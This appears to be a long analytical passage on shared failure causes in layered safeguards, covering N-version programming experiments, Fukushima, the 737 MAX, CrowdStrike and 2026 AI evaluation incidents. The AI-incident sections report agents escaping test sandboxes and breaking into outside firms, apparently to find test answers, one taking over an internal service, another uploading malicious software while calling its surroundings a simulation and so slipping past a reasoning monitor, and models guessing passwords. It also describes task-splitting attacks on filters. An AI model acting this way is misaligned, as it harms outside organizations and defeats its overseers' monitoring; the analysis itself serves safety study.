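A comparison of two projects with the same task has a similar weakness, because several things changed between them. For *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk had 34 student teams in Hong Kong rewrite the software for NASA's navigation instrument 17 years later, from a corrected specification. Exactly two programs failed together on 21,173 of 920,746 tests (1 in 43) in the NASA project, and on 57 of 100,000 (1 in 1,754) in Hong Kong. Three or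 more programs failed together 372 times in the NASA project and never in Hong Kong. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stable specification, but also to better programming courses and a cleaner protocol.

The programs in the Hong Kong experiment failed almost independently. Only four of the 34 failed, and their individual failure rates predict about 63 joint failures under independence, compared with the 57 that occurred. The match is partly luck, because one pair failed together more often than expected and another pair less often. All 57 joint failures involved the same badly written program, whose programmers had typed in some results by hand instead of computing them. Still, the experiment shows that separate teams can produce programs that fail almost independently when few faults are left.

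Even with a good specification, teams made the same mistakes earlier in development. Eleven NASA teams failed to trim sensor readings to 12 bits, and so did four of the Hong Kong teams, who worked on another continent and in another programming language. Thirteen Hong Kong teams made the same error in the display, which Cai and colleagues suspect programmers neglected because it was one of the easiest parts of the task.

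All these improvements made programs match the specification more closely. If the specification described the wrong system, extra teams would produce what Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggests that it may then be better to build a second protective system that works on a different principle.

### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, received the original specification and ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million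 random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs that failed on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a second program fails where the first did | 1.8% | 14.7% |

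The table lists six student programs that did not fail because the original results list 21 that did, although Ron and colleagues give 24. The 18 in the second-to-last row and all of the last row follow from the published counts.

If one agent's program failed on an input, another chosen at random was eight times as likely to fail on it as in the students' experiment. The agents' counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Comparing joint failures with the number expected is misleading because it counts an input once however many programs fail on it. That measure makes the agents look more independent than the students, since the agents' 429 joint failures are 3.7 times the expected number and the students' were about ten times.

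Changing the agent or the programming language reduced shared failures less than one might hope. Ron and colleagues compared pairs in which both programs had at least one failure. Two programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%), compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) for programs from different agent systems. None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, so none appear in these pairs.

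Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Failures clustered in two of the 15 conditions, which both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents checked whether the circle that passes through all three points, called the circumcircle, was small enough. But a smaller circle can often contain the points. For example, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, while their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. If the limit is 2, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

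Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits some smaller faults, where the specification left unclear which of two angles to compare. It fits the circle mistake less well, since a smallest enclosing circle is well defined. The agents seem to have used the same familiar formula, much as the students had shared misunderstandings of geometry. The experiment can't show whether they did so because their training data overlapped or because the problem was difficult.

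Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, which averaged 131 failures each, compared with 387 for a single program. About 230 of the 387 were on inputs that no other program got wrong, and voting removed all of them. Most of these came from one very bad program. The other 157 were almost all on the 419 shared inputs, and voting reduced them only to 131. A group gets those inputs wrong if at least two of its members have the shared fault. This was true of 31% of groups, while 37.5% of single programs had the fault.

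The experiment covers one task, with only one program from each combination of agent, model and language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and 27% when the same model wrote all three.

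| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible improvement, if the same | If different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Two monitors made by giving one model different instructions would therefore probably not be very independent, although writing code and judging requests are different tasks. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Even the strongest pair of models was less reliable (97%) than the best single model (98%). Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and their calculation treats all tests of a given kind as equally hard, so some of the shortfall reflects tests that any program would fail.

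### From programs to AI safeguards

For AI safeguards, the threat model plays much the same role as the specification. If a company has two teams build filters from one threat model and tests both filters against it, the KFK result suggests that testing will remove most of the teams' own mistakes but leave most of the threat model's omissions. The experiments also suggest that having another company do the work will not remove a weakness that comes from the task itself, since students at two universities and agents from different suppliers made matching mistakes. None of the experiments involved safeguards, so these are inferences from a similar process.

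The programs in these experiments had exact right answers, which a reference program could supply, but whether a filter should block a question about medicines or explosives is often a matter of judgment. Two teams may disagree without either having made a mistake. An omission from a threat model can also be much harder to recognize than a missing case in geometry.

Another difference is that the experiments mostly examined voting, in which shared mistakes do more damage than in a stack where any one filter can block a request. No input made more than eight of the 27 student programs fail, so in any group of nine, at least one program would have been right on each input. The same guarantee would take 19 of the agents' programs. A company that stacked that many filters would turn away many legitimate users, because each filter adds its own false alarms.

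The failure rates do not apply to deliberate attacks, because the researchers drew their inputs at random. The 419 inputs that 18 of the agents' programs failed on were about 1 in 2,400 of the total, but an attacker who knew about the circle mistake could send only inputs that trigger it.

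## Accident and incident reports with one assumption behind several barriers

Accident investigators start with a real system that failed and trace the failure back through each barrier that should have stopped it. Several teams, often in different organizations, usually create the barriers in a power plant or an airliner, yet investigators have found that many of these barriers depended on the same assumption.

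### The wave height at Fukushima Daiichi

Engineers designed Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the level recorded at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The backup generators started, but within an hour a tsunami flooded the site to about 15 metres above sea level. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

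The plant's main defence against the sea was its elevation. The builders had cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, which was still well above a 3.1-metre wave. They put the seawater pumps that cooled the plant at only 4 metres. When TEPCO revised its estimate of the wave height, it modified the pumps to match but did not change the buildings behind them.

The assumption that no wave could reach the buildings removed any reason to keep electrical equipment out of the basements. Most of the 13 backup generators were there, along with batteries and much of the switchgear, the panels that route power to pumps and instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that this equipment lacked protection against a tsunami.

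Unlike the rest, three of TEPCO's 13 generators were cooled by air, so they could run without the seawater pumps. Two of these were on the ground floor of a separate building and stayed usable, but their switchgear was in the basement, which flooded, so they could not deliver power. The third, near reactor 6, was the only one that kept supplying power, and it saved reactors 5 and 6.

The emergency plans had similar gaps. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all mains and generator power, on the assumption that one or the other would soon be restored. The accident procedures relied on control-room instruments, many of which lost power when the batteries flooded, and did not cover several reactors losing power at once. The government's emergency centre, five kilometres away, also lost power and had no filters against radioactive dust, so the staff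 had to leave.

The assumed wave height explains the position of the equipment better than it explains these plans. The plans reflected a broader belief that a major accident was "simply unthinkable", in the IAEA's words, quoted by the nuclear news agency NucNet. Plant operators accepted this belief, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

The regulator could have been another barrier. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres. The company asked an engineering society to study the question but added no protection in the meantime, and the regulator did not require any. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), a commission of Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also thought the earthquake might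 have damaged reactor 1 before the wave arrived. The IAEA found no sign of this, but if the earthquake did damage the reactor, the wave height was not the only cause.

### Pilot response on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize such a movement within seconds and stop it with a procedure they knew from older 737s.

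*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope with an unwanted activation of MCAS. Because of this assumption, Boeing rated such an activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". US rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, but they are less strict about major ones. MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

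Boeing's simulator tests could not correct the rating because test pilots experienced the nose-down movement without the sensor fault that triggered it in the accidents. That fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

The same expectation affected training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed that pilots of older 737s needed only a computer course and no simulator time. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, found a commercial motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The report also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS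 in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

Certification did not catch the problem either. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, and the agency's training specialists did not know that Boeing had later made MCAS much more powerful. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the old procedure. The Ethiopian crew followed part of it and cut power to the motor MCAS was using, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that was the backup for the motor.

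The design, the hazard rating, the training and the certification were all based on the assumption that pilots would respond in time, so their agreement was no evidence that pilots would. A comparison between the two sensors would have worked however the pilots behaved, and Boeing added one after the accidents.

### One security product on 8.5 million machines

In the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, the shared cause was a safeguard. CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks from inside the core of the operating system, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that a defective update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but affected computers often crashed again when they restarted, and staff had to repair many of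 them by hand.

CrowdStrike explained the mechanism in a root cause analysis that August. The update used a type of rule that expected 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm before because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position. When a new rule checked for a specific value there, the software read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation tool also assumed 21 inputs, and the company's earlier tests had accepted anything in the 21st position, so neither the tool nor the tests caught the programmers' mistake.

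Sending the update to a few machines first would probably have revealed the fault, even though nobody suspected that number. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases afterwards. A customer's spare computer was of little use if it also ran Falcon on Windows, but Macs and Linux machines kept working.

The evidence that compliance rules encouraged adoption is indirect. A 2021 executive order required US civilian agencies to install software of this type, and the payment card industry's security standard requires protection against malware. CrowdStrike advertised Falcon as a way to meet such requirements. But the rules do not name a supplier, so they help explain why so many computers had security software, not why so many had Falcon. A Microsoft spokesman also pointed to a 2009 agreement with the European Commission, which he said obliged Microsoft to give outside security companies the same deep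 access to Windows that its own products had. The Commission replied that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the agreement.

### The AI test environments of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and from OpenAI's own systems, without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI, AI agents running on the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in supporting software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test.

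OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using internet access they should not have had. A monitoring alert in late June led to an investigation, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They closed the known weaknesses and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. Agents began using a different weakness the next day.

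OpenAI attributes the incident to unexpected cooperation between agents, unknown software flaws and indirect routes through its network. Its main recommendation is that organizations stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, but it does not trace these causes to a single assumption. It also calls for overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. All three incidents happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company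 had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, also in a test that Irregular had built.

OpenAI had run the Hugging Face test itself, so the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's incidents did not have a supplier in common. But both companies had turned off product safeguards on a similar assumption, that isolation would prevent harm. Anthropic says this approach is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The assumption failed in different ways, as OpenAI's models broke through working controls, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, warns against merging the two failures into one story.

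The reports do not establish where the assumption came from. One developer could have copied the practice from another, or each could have adopted it separately because filters interfere with measuring a model's full ability. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes running tests with the filters off and the internet on as common practice. In AISI's own incident, in late July, it had deliberately given the models internet access, so the incident did not depend on an assumption that they were isolated. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

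| | OpenAI's own test | Tests at Irregular | Test at AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers whose models were involved | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Internet access | Restricted | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| How models reached outside systems | Through a software flaw | Through the open connection | Through the open connection |
| What first led the tester or developer to its models' activity | An alert on OpenAI's internal systems | Anthropic's review of old runs | An alert about unusual data transfers |

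Several developers had incidents at Irregular because they shared it as a supplier. OpenAI (2026) disclosed one there that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Meta attributed another to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Google was affected too. At a conference covered by Bloomberg, Irregular's chief executive said the isolation had not been set up as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. The pattern resembles the CrowdStrike outage, and AI developers depend on shared suppliers for other safeguards too.

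It is less clear how much the incidents at Irregular had in common. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one test scenario, in which an invented target's name happened to match a real website. That fits OpenAI's account and one of Anthropic's incidents. But Anthropic's first report describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. All of them had the open connection, but Irregular has not explained whether one setting caused it everywhere or staff repeated the mistake.

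In Anthropic's tests, the belief that the environment was closed affected more than one barrier. It was the reason the tests ran without the usual filters, and it was included in the instructions to Claude, which made the model less likely to hold back. Anthropic later ran a new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, on the most worrying incident, in which its Mythos 5 model uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor treated that description as true and missed the incident. Anthropic's product filters for cyberattacks, which judge requests by other criteria, would have blocked all three of the incidents in its first report.

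The false instruction was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude's reasoning referred to a simulation. It withdrew that assessment after a longer study. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous.

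### Mechanism, frequency and hindsight

A good investigation can establish the mechanism behind an accident. At Fukushima, investigators documented where the switchgear was, why it was there and what happened when it flooded. Finding the same mechanism in unrelated industries makes it more credible that AI safeguards can fail this way, but does not show how often they will.

One reason is that investigators study only the cases in which every barrier failed, and shared causes are over-represented among those. In the earlier example of layers that all miss the same 0.5% of harmful requests, those requests make up a third of each layer's failures but 98% of the harmful requests that get past two layers. Someone who read reports only on requests that got past both would conclude that nearly all safeguard failures have a shared cause.

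Comparing a failed plant with one that survived helps explain an accident, but few accident reports do this. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima to the 2011 earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it had been built almost 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely. This supports the view that elevation mattered at Fukushima. It also shows that a plant can depend heavily on one assumption and survive because the assumption is cautious enough.

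The available rates for the AI incidents vary enormously. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first review found six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 out of 122, or about 1 in 12, and nine of those 10 involved Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs. An average of these rates would mean little because the tasks, models and access rules were different. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

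The record of known cases is also incomplete. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not tell a reporter whether it had other affected clients. Most of the published detail comes from the companies involved, which have reputations and legal interests to protect. An outside check of OpenAI's case, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), was based on six days at the company's premises.

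Hindsight makes an assumption look more obviously wrong than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how an episode ended rate that ending as more likely, and are largely unaware that the knowledge has influenced them. In 2008, TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres was one calculation among several and assumed an earthquake in a place with no record of one that size, though the estimate looks decisive now. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019. In a civil case, which has a different standard of proof, another court ordered four to pay about 13 trillion yen in damages in 2022, and an appeal court reversed that order in 2025. The two civil courts also disagreed with each other about whether the executives should have foreseen the disaster. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that it recognized only in hindsight that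 some of its own early warnings were grounds for responding sooner.

Investigators of AI incidents, unlike investigators of a flood, can restart the same model from a chosen point in the record and see whether it behaves the same way again. One of Anthropic's models kept attacking in most reruns of an incident in which it had originally stopped after identifying the target as real. In July, the company had taken the original stop as an encouraging sign.

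## What developers' documents show about who specifies each safeguard

Accident investigators usually find a shared assumption only after it has done harm. Researchers can look for shared assumptions in AI safeguards earlier, because developers publish usage policies, technical papers and system cards (reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards). In these documents, developers often name the team or text that determines what a safeguard has to catch. Anthropic has published enough of them for readers to trace one text through several layers of safeguards.

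### The texts behind Anthropic's safeguards

At Anthropic, one team works on nearly every layer of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with Claude. It also advises the people who train the model, tests whether the model follows the policy, runs filters that detect violations, and investigates misuse after release.

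| Safeguard | What sets its scope | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Claude's constitution, with advice based on the Usage Policy | Fine-tuning teams and the Safeguards team |
| General filters | Usage Policy | Safeguards team |
| Filters for weapons and cyberattacks | Threat models, and a constitution or list of categories for each subject | Anthropic's safeguards researchers |
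| Tests with harmful requests | Usage Policy | Anthropic's policy experts |
| Monitoring after release | Usage Policy, and unusual patterns of use | Safeguards team |

Anthropic uses "constitution" for two kinds of text. Claude's constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. A filter's constitution lists allowed and forbidden content in one subject, such as chemical weapons. The safeguards therefore don't all rely on the same document, but Anthropic writes all of the documents.

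The tests cover subjects from the same policy as the filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to the public and has stricter filters. Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For longer conversations, policy experts wrote the aims and tactics of an imaginary user, and another Claude model played that user. Anthropic also has outside specialists test the model on topics "covered under our Usage Policy".

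### From a written list to a test score

Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains from a written list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that uses much less compute.

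The process starts with the constitution, which lists forbidden and allowed categories. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. Without the allowed categories, the filter would block too many ordinary questions.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs make more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these. An automated attacker adds more, starting from the same forbidden requests. Anthropic mixes in ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms.

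The newer version has two filters. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, which checks every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second, a small Claude model that reads the request and the answer together. The system blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. Both filters are trained on examples that come from the constitution.

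To test the system, Anthropic gave testers eight questions about CBRN weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded the answers against a rubric it had compiled for each question, listing details that often appear when a model without safeguards answers. A tester's answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

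In about 1,736 hours and roughly 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions. The filters flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers of the previous generation of filters found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have been expected to find about four in the new system, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The new filters are clearly hard to beat on these questions, but there is weaker evidence that they are harder to beat than the old ones.

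Anthropic has since adapted the method to cyberattacks. In 2026 it published the categories, which sort uses into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Fable 5.1's filters reached the top score when Anthropic tested them on examples from the harmful categories.

The policy also determines what counts as a successful attack. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one consisted of work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that the policy permits. Four of those ten led to a working attack, each time with help from a weaker model, and Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well alone. Even if that is right, when a policy permits each part of a harmful task, a filter based on it will let the parts through and a grader applying it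 will see no violation.

Other developers build filters from lists too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a freely downloadable guard model whose constitution has 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Companies that adopt the model also adopt those categories. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI safeguard in which a fast filter checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a slower filter then examines those that are. A conversation about a biological weapon that nobody had listed would at least reach the slower filter, though that filter still needs some description of what to block.

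### A harm that is missing from the list

Suppose a CBRN constitution leaves out one type of weapon. The model that writes the training examples produces none about that weapon, so the filters never learn to block requests about it. Testers get no question about it, and graders have no rubric for it. Even if the filters missed every such request, the developer could truthfully report one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

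The filters would probably catch some of these requests, since they are built from general language models and one weapon can resemble another. But Anthropic's best evidence of such generalization is about new ways to disguise harmful requests rather than new kinds of harm. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, the model with the filters refused over 95% of attempts that used methods absent from the training data, compared with 14% without them. All those attempts sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution. *HaloGuard 1.0* includes a catch-all category for other harmful content, which may help, but someone still has to think of examples for it.

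Anthropic acknowledges in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protection depends on the threat model. The report assumes an attacker with a basic scientific education who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic says protection is lower against attackers who need only a little help, or who pursue a CBRN weapon by a route it did not focus on. It considers those threats less likely but says it is uncertain.

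The 2025 report also shows how much a coverage score depends on who wrote the questions. The filters blocked 100% of the material from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack, and 72.3% and 64.6% of two outside sets of biology questions. Anthropic had not expected 100% on the outside sets because their writers had deliberately left out the most dangerous questions. That explanation is reasonable, and it means the lower scores are not failure rates. But neither kind of test could reveal a weapon missing from Anthropic's threat model, since Anthropic's questions followed that model and the outside writers avoided the dangerous questions.

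The 2026 system card describes a behaviour that Anthropic did not measure until staff noticed it by chance while reading training records. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for getting past the screen anyway. Staff then built a test, and every production Claude model tried to guess the login details in 100% of runs. Anthropic had checked its training tasks for such shortcuts, but it had used older models that were not capable enough to find them, and it had not rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. This was a fault in the model's behaviour, not misuse by a customer, but it shows how common an untested behaviour can be.

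Developers often extend their lists after an incident. The system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, sites where programmers download shared code. The card for Mythos 5.1 had no such section, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it as new. Anthropic may have added it because Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site.

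Anthropic deliberately leaves some subjects out of its cyber filters, and its cyber list names them. They include fraud without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate filters handle some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Publishing these decisions lets outsiders object to them.

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about what Fable 5's safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the behaviour a borderline case and reports that much weaker models could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique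 more than 99% of the time. By September, its policy for Fable 5.1 allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. When an automated attacker from the testing company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities and write inputs that demonstrated them, Anthropic recorded this as permitted. A similar output had counted as a bypass three months earlier, so it is hard to interpret a safeguard's test score without knowing which policy it was scored against.

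### Safeguards with other origins

Anthropic's safeguard layers reflect the views of more than one team. The teams that fine-tune the model are separate from the Safeguards team, although they discuss the model's behaviour with it at length. For the CBRN threat models, Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio and drew on a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic keeps the details of these threat models internal, so outsiders cannot judge how much the advice changed them. Specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety also help to identify areas of concern, and their findings can change the Usage Policy.

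Some of Anthropic's monitoring does not start from a list of harms, so it could find harms that nobody had listed. Anthropic groups conversations by topic to learn what people use Claude for. It summarizes the activity of whole accounts, which can reveal harm that no single message shows, and looks for unusual spikes in use. It also watches hacker forums and other outside sources for misuse that its existing detection might miss. A person would still have to recognize an unlisted harm, and some of it might have happened by then.

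Anthropic also looks for gaps in its own tests. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal staff discussions and asked it to review a draft of the system card's section on the new model's alignment. Mythos 5 reported that the draft's list of blind spots omitted some that staff knew about, such as the small number of test scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterize. Because the reviewer was another of the company's own models, it could more easily find gaps that staff had discussed than gaps that nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

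A developer can also make two filters' errors less alike by using different methods to build them, even if both learn from the same list. Cunningham and colleagues compared how filters ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing by harmfulness. The rankings of the probe and a separate Claude-based filter agreed less than those of two Claude-based filters. Combining the probe with a Claude-based filter also stopped more attacks than combining two Claude-based filters. But every exchange concerned CBRN weapons, so the experiment could not test a harm outside the list, for which neither filter would have had training examples.

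### The failure rates that are missing

Documents like these can show that several safeguards have a common origin, but they rarely include the figures needed to tell how often the safeguards fail together. Sharma and colleagues come close, reporting that on a sample of testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safeguards and 14% with refusal training. Adding a filter on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding another on answers reduced it to 0.5%.

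The answer filter therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that had got past both other layers. This is a sign of dependence only if the filter misses a smaller share of attacks that have got past refusal training alone. If it misses 25% of those too, the two filters fail independently. If it misses only 5%, it is five times as likely to fail on an attack that the request filter has already missed. The four published success rates are consistent with either possibility. The prompts came from tests on ten chosen questions, so even a complete set of rates would not cover harms outside those questions.

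*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else has planted. For AI safeguards, an outside group could write harmful requests without seeing the developer's list, and the developer could compare its filters' miss rate on those requests with the rate on its own test set. A much higher rate on the outsiders' requests would suggest gaps in the list, provided the two sets were otherwise equally difficult. Because a detailed account of what a filter misses would help attackers, developers could give the figures to a regulator or auditor instead of publishing every result.

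### The case for a single specification

A shared text makes filters easier to update. When a developer discovers a missing harm, it can add one category, generate new examples and retrain every filter that uses them. With several lists, someone would have to correct each one and might forget some. In one exercise on new attack methods, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create an updated filter and one to two hours to evaluate it, although deploying it could take days longer.

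Separate lists can also leave gaps between layers. The people who train refusals and the people who build a filter may each assume that the other layer handles stolen passwords. A single document can assign the subject to both layers, and it makes clear who has to act when something changes. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate within 30 days if new information seriously weakens the argument for the company's CBRN safeguards.

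Consistency between layers also benefits legitimate users. If two layers follow the same list and it wrongly forbids 1% of legitimate requests, users lose 1% of those requests, but they lose 2% if the layers follow different lists that each wrongly forbid a different 1%. Anthropic says a revised policy helped Fable 5.1 block less defensive security work than Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% less than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust.

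These arguments mostly support giving the layers that block requests a single list, and are much weaker support for giving testers and monitors the same one. A developer could keep one constitution for refusal training and filters, and ask a group that has not read it to write its own list of harms for testing and monitoring. Any harm that appeared only on the second list would then be a candidate for the first. The second list could be long and speculative without inconveniencing legitimate users, because testing does not block their requests.

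## Surveys and audits of shared red-team data

Many developers of guard models start from harmful requests that someone else collected. If several developers train and test on the same public red-team dataset, their safeguards may all miss an attack that the dataset omits. Researchers have counted how often the same datasets are reused and compared how guard models perform on familiar and unfamiliar requests.

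### Making a red-team dataset

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company Alibaba created training data for Qwen3Guard, its family of guard models. The developers wrote a policy with nine categories of harm, divided these into subcategories and collected a few sample requests for each. They then used a language model to write more requests like the samples. To vary the wording, they told it to include particular keywords, such as "TNT" in requests about explosives. They also paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

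Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the developers then used models without it to write the answers to be labelled. Several Qwen models labelled the examples by vote, and a Qwen translation model put the data into 15 more languages. The finished set has 1.19 million labelled requests and answers, some of them labelled by people. Other teams check more by hand. For *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), one model wrote the requests, a second checked them, a program deleted near-duplicates, and four people reviewed the result.

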